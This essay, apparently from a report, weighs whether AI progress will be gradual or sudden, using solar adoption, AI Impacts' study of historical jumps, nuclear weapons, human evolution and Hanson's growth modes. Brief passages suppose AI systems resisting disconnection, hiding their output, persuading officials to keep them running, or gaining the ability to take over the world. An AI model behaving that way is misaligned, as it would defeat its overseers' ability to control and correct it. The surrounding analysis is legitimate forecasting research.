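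The batteries resemble the missing component in some arguments for a sudden jump in AI. The supply of cheap daytime power had grown faster than grids could use it, and batteries then made that power more useful. This change has been quick by the standards of the power industry, but its pace still depends on how many batteries factories can make and builders can connect.

### Pakistan

Solar's share of electricity can rise smoothly worldwide while changing abruptly in single countries, just as a cloud freezes gradually while each of its drops freezes at once. Pakistan is one of the fastest cases on record. Solar rose from 6.6 percent of its electricity in 2022 to 18.8 percent in 2025, while the world's share rose from about 4.6 to 8.7 percent. Pakistan's solar output grew by 75 percent in 2024 and by 85 percent in 2025, and at the 2025 rate it doubles in less than 14 months.

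Panels became much cheaper because of the Chinese surplus while the Pakistani government raised grid tariffs steeply, partly to meet the conditions of loans from the International Monetary Fund. The gap between solar and grid prices therefore widened much faster than it would have from the learning curve alone. Power cuts gave people another reason to buy panels. Much of the growth came from panels on homes, farms and factories, some with no grid connection, so buyers did not have to wait for a utility's plans. By contrast, solar prices in the United States and Germany are close to double China's, which Dardour and colleagues attribute to slow permits and queues for grid connections, among other costs.

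Pakistan also has a feedback loop that the world market lacks. The state owes many of its power plants fixed payments whether or not they run. When some customers buy less from the grid, the others have to cover more of those payments. Their tariffs rise, which gives them a reason to buy panels too.

The switch to solar took three years, and anyone who looked at import records or satellite pictures could have followed it. It was sudden for grid managers, who plan decades ahead. It happened quickly because millions of people could each respond to the new price by buying panels in a shop. Customers can adopt AI services even more easily, since they need only an account.

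Other countries have followed at different times. No country got at least a tenth of its electricity from solar in 2015, but 15 did by 2020 and 50 by 2025.

### The "solar singularity" and positive tipping points

Tamlyn Hunt coined the phrase "solar singularity" in 2015, when solar supplied about 1 percent of the world's power. He argued then that the world was about halfway to running almost entirely on renewables. This makes sense if one counts doublings, because going from 0.01 to 1 percent takes as many doublings as going from 1 to 100. He also suggested that renewables would dominate the world's energy infrastructure by 2020. In Scientific American, he writes that the singularity has arrived on schedule and points out that renewables made up 92.5 percent of new generation in 2024.

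Hunt's schedule looks worse for the power system as a whole, since fossil fuels still produced 57 percent of the world's electricity in 2025. He was right about the default choice for new plants, but at least about five years too early on the whole system. His method of counting doublings must also eventually fail, because a market that is nearly full can't double again.

Liebreich used the same phrase for a scenario in which the economy reorganizes around cheap solar power and heavy industry moves to sunny countries. UnHerd compares this with the idea of an AI singularity driven by self-improving computers and finds the solar version more plausible. Liebreich's more modest point has held up well. The "sensible" forecasts of the time had solar meeting between 10 percent (the IEA's figure) and 25 percent of the world's power demand by 2050. Solar had almost reached 10 percent by 2025.

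Climate researchers use the term "positive tipping point" for the point after which a clean technology keeps spreading without further help. In *The momentum of the solar energy transition*, Nijsse and colleagues (2023) simulated the world's power markets and concluded that solar may already have passed such a point. In their model, solar dominates electricity by the middle of the century even if governments add no new climate policies. They also name obstacles that could stop it, including unstable grids and a lack of finance in poor countries. In *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, Kopp and colleagues (2024) object to the term "tipping point" because people use it for many processes that work differently.

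The tipping point that Nijsse and colleagues describe is a point of no return, and the change that follows takes decades. Most people who hear the phrase "tipping point" probably imagine something faster. A forecast that AI will "tip" the economy is ambiguous in the same way, because it might mean that the change will be quick or only that nobody will be able to stop it.

### Two curves that cross

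Christiano thinks solar fits a general pattern in which a new kind of technology usually starts out worse than the old one and needs years of work to catch up. In a small field, nobody may notice the new technology until it has overtaken the old one, but in a large field people see its potential value early and invest heavily well before the crossover. Observers can then plot a continuous curve for each technology and have plenty of data to estimate when the two will cross. His other examples are digital computers, early cars and deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Writing in 2021, he considered deep learning useless for almost every task but expected it to overtake people and other software fairly soon in a huge range of important work.

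He allows for one kind of surprise, in which a private project may put in, say, 20 person-years of work before announcing anything, so that its gradual progress looks like a sudden jump to outsiders. He thinks such surprises get smaller relative to the field as the field grows.

Christiano's critic accepted much of this but doubted that it made powerful AI predictable. Solar panels and deep learning each began as a new idea, and people could watch them mature from theory to laboratory demonstration to commercial product only once that idea existed. Until then, there is no second curve to watch. A new method that replaced deep learning might be unlikely to appear in any given year but unsurprising within ten. The critic also asked which stage of maturity matters. A commercial product has to be reliable, easy to use and compatible with what customers already own. A dangerous AI might need none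 of these, so it could arrive before the commercial crossover that Christiano would be watching for.

The critic also objected that someone who believes crowded fields progress smoothly can always explain a jump afterwards by defining the field more narrowly. For example, few people were working on powered aircraft when the Wright brothers flew, but many were working on flight if balloons and airships count. A third participant replied that progress in narrow fields should indeed be jumpier, and that a technology that could rival the rest of the world's output should be considered at the scale of trillions of dollars, where no company has ever appeared out of nowhere.

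The solar case supports Christiano's view on the availability of data. The world had built panels on a large scale for over a decade before they could compete without subsidies, and prices and sales were public. But official forecasts were far too low, so even a crossover that is visible in the data can surprise people who don't extrapolate the trend. The comparison with solar doesn't help with the question of danger, because no stage of a solar panel's development is dangerous. Christiano told the critic that he was predicting smooth gains in performance, and was not claiming that the risk would emerge gradually.

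### Applying the model to AI

AI competes with human work, and each task has its own crossover point. The price of AI has been falling far faster than the price of solar panels. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

The faster prices fall, the more closely the crossovers follow each other. Suppose the ratio of human labor costs to AI costs varies by a factor of 1,000 across tasks. If AI prices fell by 7 percent a year, as solar prices did, the crossovers would be spread over more than 90 years. If they fell by a factor of 5 a year, the crossovers would all happen within about four years, and at a factor of 10, within three. On price alone, the model predicts a much more abrupt change for AI than solar brought about.

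The price of running an AI is often a small part of the total cost of using it. Suppose a person can do a task in an hour for $40. An AI attempts it for $1, and a person spends 15 minutes checking the result, which costs $10. If the AI has failed, the person does the task for the full $40. With a success rate of p, the expected cost is 11 + 40(1 − p) dollars, so using the AI saves money when p is above 27.5 percent. If the AI's price falls to 10 cents, the break-even success rate only drops to about 25 percent. A tenfold price cut, which would have transformed the solar industry, makes little difference here because most of the cost of using the AI is in checking its work.

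The same example could contain a real threshold. Suppose that an unnoticed error does $1,040 of damage. Skipping the check then costs 1 + 1,040(1 − p) dollars, which is cheaper than checking once p exceeds 99 percent. At 99 percent, both methods cost $11.40, so the employer's costs do not jump when it stops checking. But the human time per task drops from about 15 minutes to zero, and the number of available checkers no longer limits how much work the AI can do. An improvement from 98.9 to 99.1 percent would hardly show on a test but could change how a whole department works. This is close to what we would expect for a single buyer based on the report's solar cases. Across the economy, the damage from an error varies widely between tasks, so the switches would come at different levels of reliability.

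Solar power is easy to measure, and a kilowatt-hour is the same whoever makes it, so buyers can compare suppliers almost entirely on price. The cost of reaching a given test score with AI is a much poorer guide for buyers, because tests leave out much of what a job involves. Some tasks are also beyond any existing AI at any price, and for those the crossover depends on ability.

AI adoption has risen much more slowly than AI prices have fallen. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, the share of businesses that reported using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 percent in autumn 2023 to nearly 10 percent in August 2025. At the rate Gundlach and colleagues estimate, prices would have fallen at least 15-fold in that time. The bureau later widened the question to cover any business function, so its more recent, higher figures aren't directly comparable. The survey also counts a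 firm that uses AI once a fortnight the same as one that has reorganized around it, so it can show that use is spreading but not what share of the work AI does.

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no level of AI ability will bring sudden economic effects. In their view, a technology changes the economy only as firms develop products from it and people reorganize their work, which has taken decades with earlier general-purpose technologies. They therefore expect that the arrival of AGI would not be obvious in the way a nuclear explosion is, and that a company's announcement that it had built AGI would change little by itself.

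The world's solar record fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument well. Solar passed a clear economic threshold, and the power system kept changing at its own pace. Pakistan fits less well, because the pace there depended on how many people could act without waiting for an institution. It is an open question how far AI can spread the way solar did in Pakistan. A freelancer can start using AI in an afternoon, but a hospital has to deal with liability, records and staff. Narayanan and Kapoor also assume that people will do most of the adapting. If AI systems could redesign a firm's procedures and train its staff, adaptation would speed up too.

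### Where solar panels and AI differ

Solar panels do not help make better solar panels. Their learning curve depends on factories, engineers and banks, and it stops if people stop building. AI already writes software and helps with research, including research on AI, so its progress could come to depend on its own output. The cost model takes the falling price as given, so it cannot be used to predict what would happen in that case.

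Solar panels also have no goals. If a country regrets its solar farms, it can disconnect them, and the panels will not resist, hide their output or persuade officials to leave them on. Being cheaper than grid electricity doesn't give them power over the people who buy them. An employer could use a cost crossover in AI to decide when to replace a worker. But whether AI systems could take control depends on what they can do against opposition, which market prices don't measure.

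## How often past technologies improved in sudden jumps

Solar power improved smoothly, but it is only one technology, and people who expect AI to improve in a sudden jump can cite the atomic bomb as a counterexample. Finding out which pattern is more typical requires applying the same measure to many technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) is an attempt to do this.

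### How AI Impacts counted jumps

The researchers started by asking for examples, offering between $50 and $500 for a strong historical case, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. They also searched Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* reports that this produced around ninety suggestions, many of which the researchers set aside for lack of data. They ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis.

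For each new record, they extended the earlier trend and calculated how far ahead of it the record was:

J = (x₂ − x₁)/r − (t₂ − t₁)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the old and new records, t₁ and t₂ their dates, r the past rate of progress per year, and J the size of the jump in years. Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new machine reaches 800 today, that is 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years. If the past trend looked exponential, the researchers compared the logarithms of the records instead. Because the formula subtracts the time that has passed, it does not count a jump when a field makes no progress for a century and then suddenly returns to its past trend.

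AI Impacts found 88 jumps worth more than ten years of progress, 39 of them worth more than a hundred. They occurred in 20 of the 38 trends. One event can cause jumps in several trends, and the 88 jumps came from 63 events. Many of the jumps were in trends too irregular or short to extrapolate with confidence. The researchers therefore judged which jumps were "robust", meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the past trend. Fifteen events produced robust jumps, and ten of those events produced robust jumps worth more than a hundred years. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each of the ten.

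| Event | What jumped | Years of past progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
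| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per mass | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Temperature of superconductors | 140 |

An earlier AI Impacts page, written before the group had finished searching, reported "around five" verified jumps of more than about ten years. The closest figure in the full study is its count of fifteen robust events, since the total of 63 includes many that wouldn't stand out on a graph. Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". She had put too much weight on how hard it was to find good examples. Later suggestions were better, and the team also found jumps where it wasn't looking for them.

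In the study, an average trend had 0.001 large robust jumps per year, or about a 1 percent chance of one in any given decade, but about 14 percent of its progress came from such jumps. The share of progress is the better starting point for AGI, because people define AGI by a level of ability, not by a date. If AI were like the average trend, the chance that a large jump would carry it past any particular level would be about one in seven. That is too high to call "extremely low", as the earlier page did, although the way AI Impacts chose its trends probably inflates this estimate.

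### Nuclear weapons

Engineers rate an explosive by how much TNT would do the same job. Over roughly a thousand years, the best rating rose from about 0.5 to about 2, which is two doublings. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500, another eleven doublings. At the earlier rate of 500 years per doubling, that increase would have taken over 5,500 years. The more detailed calculation in AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives about 7,000 years. Extending the old trend as a straight line instead gives about three million years from the same rough figures. The jump was enormous on any reasonable reading, but its exact size means little because it depends so heavily on how one extends the trend.

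Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, quantifies the gap between chemical and nuclear energy that made the jump so large. A kilogram of material typically holds about a hundred thousand times as much nuclear energy as chemical energy. The weakest nuclear source holds about a thousand times as much as the strongest chemical one, so even a very inefficient nuclear bomb would have been more powerful than every chemical explosive.

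Nuclear explosives may well have become much cheaper than TNT for the same explosive power, but apparently not in one step. In 2014 dollars, the explosive power of a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920 from TNT itself and $5,600 from ammonium nitrate. In 1946 it cost about $16,800 from an atomic bomb, counting only the expense of building one more bomb, or $111,000 if the cost of the whole Manhattan Project is spread over the first nine bombs. Under a 2013 American plan for 3,000 new weapons, it would cost about $400.

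AI Impacts admits this evidence is weak. The price of an early bomb, $25 million at the time, comes from a pilot's answer to an admiral just before takeoff. The prices of TNT and ammonium nitrate leave out the rest of a conventional bomb, and none of the figures include the cost of delivery. A B-29 bomber could carry about nine tons, so delivering 20,000 tons of TNT would have taken more than two thousand flights. A comparison that included planes and crews might show a jump in cost-effectiveness after all.

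### The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic

Ships held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919. Passenger liners had competed for it for about eighty years, raising it slowly. Then John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew from Newfoundland to Ireland in a modified bomber at an average of 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equaled 351 years of progress at the earlier rate.

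Planes had become faster gradually. Grace notes that the Wright brothers' 1903 plane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, which the record liner averaged in 1909. If the plane could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. But early planes flew hundreds of feet, and the crossing required about 1,600 miles. Planes grew faster for sixteen years before they could fly far enough to affect the transatlantic record, which then reflected all of that progress at once.

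Intercontinental missiles made a similar jump in 1957. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so it needs a launch speed of roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The first to do so was bound to be much faster than any plane. Grace points out that anyone plotting the speeds of rockets and planes could have forecast this jump, because rockets were improving faster and the speed they needed was known. A sudden change in one measure can therefore be predictable from a gradual change in another.

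### Chess programs

AI Impacts' earlier page reported a jump in chess ratings in 2007 equal to a bit over five years of progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, part of the full study, uses year-end ratings and finds a four-year jump in 2008. It finds no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018, so chess does not add to the total of 88.

Part of even this small jump came from a change in the test hardware. The Swedish association that rates chess programs moved some of them to a much faster computer at about the time a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Two other rating lists that had not changed their hardware also jumped, so better software contributed too. Anyone looking for jumps in AI scores also has to separate the effect of better programs from that of bigger computers.

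### What the method cannot show

AI Impacts searched specifically for sudden jumps and paid people for tips about them, so its 38 trends are not a representative sample of technologies. Twelve of the trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts treats this share as a loose upper limit on how often jumps occur in similar trends. Some of the trends covered only short periods, which could have hidden jumps, but the selection bias probably had a larger effect.

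Early records are a weak basis for any trend. By the formula, Columbus's second voyage was a jump of 1,465 years in transatlantic speed, but the only voyage to compare it with was his first, when he did not yet know where he was going. Two obscure cotton gins of 1747 and 1788 appear to be jumps of over a thousand years each, perhaps only because nobody has found records of earlier machines. These cases are a good reason to rely on the ten robust events rather than the 39 large jumps.

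The method excludes first entries, such as a brand's first scooter. This matters because a new kind of machine can score high on some measure from the start. The first airplane was about 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build an albatross-sized one first. AI Impacts answers that if the new trait is important, it should also show up in some broader measure with a longer history. An AGI that revolutionized the economy, for example, would cause a jump in the ability to turn resources into profit, and jumps in broad measures are rare. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on the same historical record, so it isn't independent evidence against a jump.

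Whether progress looks like a sudden jump depends on what is measured and which past trend it is compared with. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. That was a huge advance for a message of 140 characters, but a ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the size of British warships had been following a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply and reaches infinity at a definite date, in this case the late 1860s. The ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Growth did not keep following the curve, and by many measures nobody built a bigger ship for forty years.

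Counting jumps can miss changes in the rate of progress. According to AI Impacts, the number of books produced in Western Europe had been doubling every 104 years and began doubling every 43 years soon after the invention of the printing press, though the press caused no clear jump. Faster progress often follows a jump when there is one. Grace saw a fairly sharp change in the growth rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress over the next few years rather than a return to the old trend.

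### Payoff thresholds and what competition does to them

A boat builder may add a few miles of range every year but gain little until a boat can reach the next island. The range needed to get there is a payoff threshold, a level of performance at which a technology's value jumps even though its performance rises smoothly. AI could have such a threshold even if every test score rises gradually.

AI Impacts replies that even when a technology's performance jumps, competition should keep the value people get for their money from jumping with it. Suppose an ordinary gun fires bullets at 100 meters per second and is worth $100, while one that reached 500 would be worth $10,000. Manufacturers will be willing to spend almost $10,000 to make the faster gun, so the first ones might cost $9,500. Their buyers get a much better gun but only slightly more value for their money, and the price then falls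 as manufacturers learn.

If this is right, technical features should jump more often than measures closer to what people want. The historical study by AI Impacts gives this some support. It found large jumps in 11 of 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships, but in none of the six trends that tracked how well a product does its main job. Nuclear weapons also fit, if one accepts the weak evidence on cost. But six trends is few, and some of the 16 overlap, since the same pyramid or tower can set a record in several of them. Hardly any trend measured value for money directly.

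The reply assumes that manufacturers know where the threshold is. Suppose instead that they believe a little more speed is always worth a little more money. In an ordinary year, they raise the speed from 490 to 510 meters per second, which adds $2 to the cost of each gun. The new gun is worth $10,000 and costs about $100 to make, so the added cost offsets almost none of the hundredfold jump in value. Sellers may raise the price once they notice, but this only changes who gets the gain.

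Partial foresight removes part of the jump. If manufacturers think there is a 10 percent chance that the threshold exists, the fast gun is worth about $1,000 to them on average, and they will spend up to that much on it. If the threshold does exist, they get a gun worth $10,000 for $1,000, and value for money jumps tenfold. In this simple model, the remaining jump equals one divided by the probability that manufacturers gave to the threshold.

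Experts can fail to foresee a threshold, as they did with superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough. Physicists thought a 1957 theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found an unexpected kind of ceramic that superconducted at about that temperature, and a year later YBa₂Cu₃O₇ did so above 90. This crossed a payoff threshold at 77 kelvin, the boiling point of liquid nitrogen, which is a far cheaper coolant than liquid helium. Competition had not driven up the cost of reaching this threshold, because few people thought it was possible. The economic effect was still modest because the new ceramics were brittle and hard to make into wire.

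AI developers are closer to the gun makers who don't know about the threshold. They can predict some test scores from computing power, but not which score would mean that a system could run a company or a laboratory by itself. Competition also makes progress gradual only in what customers pay for. AI Impacts lists "ability to take over the world" among the things that might jump at a payoff threshold, but its reply is about economic value, and no market rewards gradual progress toward a takeover. That ability might still grow gradually if it consisted of skills that customers want, such as planning and programming.

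### Competing with people

AI could have a threshold because it competes with people, even if no level of intelligence is special in itself. People do most of the world's valuable work, so an AI that goes from slightly worse than a person to slightly better might suddenly be worth far more. This human-competition threshold would explain why AI should jump when most technologies don't, since few compete with something as widespread as human labor.

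AI Impacts thinks the phase transition model is weak, because people differ widely in skill and the gap between person and machine differs from task to task. An AI would pass the worst performers first and the best much later, just as solar power became cheaper than grid power in one country after another. A single employer may switch from a person to a machine overnight, but all employers would switch together only if people were nearly alike in some ability that matters everywhere. AI Impacts says it would reconsider if evidence showed that people were this similar.

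A related argument is that machines' uneven skills could cause jumps. To replace a driver, a car has to be good enough at everything, and by then it may be far better than people at some things, such as noticing bicycles. Bicycle safety might therefore jump when self-driving cars become common. AI Impacts replies that people can usually make use of a machine's strengths before it replaces them, as drivers already do with computer navigation. It concedes that this doesn't work for everything. A computer's reaction speed is little use to a driver who still has to turn the wheel. Such jumps are most likely in abilities that people can't use in this way, which may include an AI's speed of thought.

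### Yudkowsky's examples

Astral Codex Ten lists the cases Yudkowsky finds most telling, including the Wright brothers, Bitcoin and AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In his view, such inventions came from finding the right idea. The Wright brothers built the first plane that could fly, rather than taking a failed plane and giving it four times the wingspan.

Gradualists answer that the Wright brothers' flight was the first of its kind but changed little at first. Airplanes took another sixteen years to beat ships across the Atlantic, and regular passenger flights on that route began only in 1939. Bitcoin was also a new kind of currency, but few payments were made with it at first. Its first known purchase, of two pizzas, came more than a year after its launch. Narrow measures jump easily, and broader measures show whether the jump mattered. Yudkowsky could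 fairly respond that the slow start of airplanes is not reassuring if an AI can have its effect without runways, factories or customers.

AlphaGo is harder for gradualists to dismiss, because people had been writing and ranking Go programs for decades. The Astral Codex Ten post agrees with Yudkowsky that it was a real discontinuity. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes an AI Impacts list of research projects that calls Go a "particularly important" case to check, with an adjustment for hardware. The adjustment matters because AlphaGo ran on far more computing power than its predecessors. But Go is not among the study's 38 trends. Its two AI trends are chess and image labeling, and for image labeling it had only two years of earlier data. So its finding of no large jumps in AI rests on very little evidence and leaves out the strongest candidate. Christiano's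 point about small fields suggests another answer for gradualists, which is that a large company had entered a contest with little money in it. That could hardly happen in AI today.

Christiano's examples include the Industrial Revolution, chess programs, computers and ships, though the *Great Eastern* makes ships an awkward choice. Each side can keep citing cases that favor its view, which Alexander's post calls by an old name, "reference class tennis". A reference class is the group of past cases used to judge a new one. AI is an invention, like the computer, which took decades to become useful, but the atomic bomb was an invention too. Alexander parodies this kind of argument by saying that AI must be slow because its metal case makes it like a turtle, and fast because it is dangerous like a tiger. According to the post, Yudkowsky concluded in 2013 that the analogies contradict each other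 too much to settle anything, and that one has to reason about how AI would work.

### Two physicists in 1870

An imagined debate between two physicists in 1870 about whether explosives will ever improve in one large jump shows what such reasoning can add to a historical average. The gradualist says that gunpowder and dynamite already exist, that many people are working on explosives, and that progress will come in small steps. Given the record up to then, this is the right default.

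The catastrophist argues that the sun would have burned out within thousands of years if its heat came from any known chemical reaction. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had calculated that a sun heated by shrinking under its own weight could last only some tens of millions of years, and the catastrophist believes the Earth is much older. The catastrophist concludes that the sun must have an unknown source of energy, and sees no reason to expect that source to be about as strong as dynamite when people learn to release it. The gradualist replies that nobody understands the sun and that Thomson's calculation may be wrong.

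The catastrophist could even have estimated the amount of energy involved. Each kilogram of the sun gives off about 6,000 joules a year. Over 300 million years, that comes to 1.8 trillion joules, more than 400,000 times the energy in a kilogram of TNT. The weak point in this estimate was the age of the Earth. Thomson trusted his own calculation and concluded that the Earth was young, while many geologists disagreed. The catastrophist was right, but could not have known that it would take another 75 years for anyone to learn to use the new energy.

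A low base rate should carry little weight when something already exists that known methods fall far short of producing. In the AI debate, the human brain is the counterpart of the sun. People who expect a jump think the brain does something that today's AI doesn't, while gradualists think it does more of what AI already does. Nobody has a calculation like Thomson's showing that present methods can't reach human ability with more computing power and data. Each human skill that those methods do reach makes it less likely that they lack something the brain has.

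Even finding a missing ingredient would not guarantee that AI would jump past human ability. The first nuclear bomb outdid all chemical explosives because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones that a crude design was enough. The first airplane also used a new method, but it was slower than a train.

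## Human evolution and the growth of the world economy as precedents

Besides inventions, people who expect AI to cross a threshold cite two other precedents for sudden change. One is human evolution, in which one kind of ape came to dominate the planet. The other is the rare occasions when the world economy began to grow many times faster than before. Both changes were far bigger than a new speed record for ships, but each happened only once or twice, and the evidence about how is poor.

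### Chimpanzees and people

Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, such as a visual cortex for sight and a hippocampus for memory. Yudkowsky and Soares point out on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people have no extra "engineering" module to explain why they reached the moon and chimpanzees didn't. The main differences are that human brains are larger, have a more developed prefrontal cortex, and differ in some of their wiring. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, but a huge gap in ability opened up quickly by the standards of evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that those brains crossed a threshold, and that AI can probably cross one too.

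A rhesus monkey has about 6 billion neurons, a chimpanzee an estimated 28 billion and a person about 86 billion. Astral Codex Ten recounts Yudkowsky's argument that the number roughly quadrupled both from monkey to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human, but the first increase had fairly unremarkable results while the second led to mathematics and spaceships. Similarly, a developer who keeps enlarging AI models might see modest gains from most increases and an enormous gain from one.

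Other animals show that a large brain is not enough to produce technology. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement, so the cortex may be a better comparison. The long-finned pilot whale has more neurons in its cortex than we do, and it has no technology either. This may be partly because it has no hands, in which case the human threshold depended on the body as well as the brain.

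AI models have already quadrupled in size several times. OpenAI's language model GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. An unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion, which would be 1,200 times as many as GPT-2, or about five quadruplings in four years. Yudkowsky and Soares cite these figures to show how quickly AI can grow fourfold, the factor that separates our brains from those of chimpanzees. The same figures show that a quadrupling usually doesn't cause a takeoff, although nobody knows how to convert parameters into neurons.

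The Astral Codex Ten post also applies evolution's timing to AI. It puts about seven million years between chimpanzees and people, out of 500 million years of animal evolution. The same fraction of AI's 70-year history is about one year. A chimpanzee-level AI probably couldn't double world output, so going from there to human level in a year would count as a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. The post acknowledges that this comparison is forced, and there is no reason to expect AI research to keep to evolution's proportions.

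### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the ability to design technology, do science or build up a culture, because their survival depends very little on these things. Simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at them, even though evolution had never favored those changes. When our ancestors came to live in a way that rewarded such abilities, evolution could improve them quickly, so on his account human intelligence came from an overhang of simple improvements that had been available all along.

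Alexander compares human evolution to a company that improves its products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When it opens one, sales jump from almost zero to millions, which is possible only because the company had neglected something obvious. Evolution similarly wasn't selecting for usefulness. Competition gives AI developers a strong incentive to look for changes that make their systems more useful, so Christiano expects them to make such improvements as they go, leaving less potential for a sudden jump.

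Yudkowsky answers that evolution didn't select people for nuclear engineering either. It selected them for chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and the resulting brains were general enough to build a reactor. A chimpanzee can't build one because the job draws on physics, chemistry, metallurgy and many other fields that its ancestors never needed. He grants that progress should look at least somewhat different when developers aim for generality directly. He thinks GPT-3 already covered a wide range of tasks but understood them less deeply than a chimpanzee would. But he doesn't think this guarantees an intermediate stage in which AI is nearly as general as people and has a modest effect on the world.

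Christiano's reply seems right for abilities that developers measure and pay for, but it is weaker for abilities that arise as side effects, as engineering ability did in humans. Developers train AI on stand-ins for usefulness, such as predicting text or passing tests, and abilities that those stand-ins don't measure could still change abruptly. Alexander concluded that the chimpanzee case deserves little weight, and noted that Yudkowsky keeps returning to it despite objecting to arguments from analogy.

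### Culture as the threshold

The timing of human history leads some researchers to think that the threshold was in culture, the stock of knowledge that people learn from each other and add to, rather than in brain size. *Homo sapiens* appeared roughly 300,000 years ago with a brain about as large as ours, and Neanderthals had brains at least as large. Yet people began farming only about 12,000 years ago and building steam engines only about 300 years ago. If a larger brain had been sufficient for civilization, civilization should have come much sooner.

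An experiment from 2007 supports them. Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to about a hundred chimpanzees, a hundred two-and-a-half-year-old children and a smaller group of orangutans. The children did no better than the chimpanzees at problems about space, quantities and causes, but at social problems, such as learning a solution by watching someone else, they were right about twice as often as either kind of ape. The experiment can't show how large the gap in physical reasoning would be between adult humans and adult apes who had grown up without any culture, and it would be unethical to raise people that way to find out.

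A simple model shows how learning from others can have a feedback threshold. Suppose each generation passes on 97 percent of what it knows and makes new discoveries equal to 2 percent. The stock of knowledge shrinks by 1 percent a generation, until little remains beyond what people can work out for themselves. If slightly better teaching raises the share passed on to 99 percent, the stock grows by 1 percent a generation instead. After a thousand generations, or about 25,000 years, it is about 21,000 times as large (1.01¹⁰⁰⁰), even though no individual has become noticeably cleverer.

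The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks Tasmania shows the loop running backward. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago, leaving a population of a few thousand. Archaeologists have found bone tools in the older layers but not in those of the last 3,000 years or so. Henrich argues that such a small group had too few experts to keep difficult skills alive. Others think the Tasmanians gave up tools they no longer needed, so the case is weak evidence at most.

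Larger brains and culture may both have mattered, since a larger brain can make someone a better pupil, but the two explanations lead to different forecasts for AI. If humans crossed the threshold because individual brains improved, a somewhat larger model might suddenly become far more capable on its own. If they crossed it through culture, AI already has access to part of the human advantage, because models learn from what people have written. Yudkowsky and Soares concede something similar when they say that AI had some knowledge of language, science and industry from the start, so these need not be thresholds for it. AI would then have to cross a different threshold, where AI systems preserve and extend each other's discoveries faster than those discoveries are lost or become outdated. Researchers could look for this in groups of AI systems working over months, since a test of a single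 model might not detect it.

### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. For most of that time, he inferred output from population, assuming that people lived close to subsistence. He found three long periods of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the one before. His 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, gives rounded figures.

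| Growth mode | Time for output to double | Number of doublings | Time taken to switch to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | About 250,000 years | 9 | Not known |
| Farming | About 900 years | 7 | A few thousand years |
| Industry | About 15 years | 10 by 2008 | A few centuries |

Growth became about 250 times faster with farming and 60 times faster with industry. Hanson wrote that another change of this kind would cut the world economy's doubling time to between a week and a month. Dividing a 15-year doubling time by 60 and 250 gives three months and three weeks, so he probably started from the six-year doubling time in his preferred model. If the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear sign, and might grow a millionfold in the two years after that. Hanson was the gradualist in the 2008 debate with Yudkowsky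 in the sense that he expected many people and firms to contribute, but he did not expect the result to be slow.

He suggests that a new mode may become possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. This is a threshold model, with the size of the economy as the control variable and its growth rate as the outcome variable. A new mode might also be visible on a small scale before it affects the economy as a whole. For example, the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took about a century to double.

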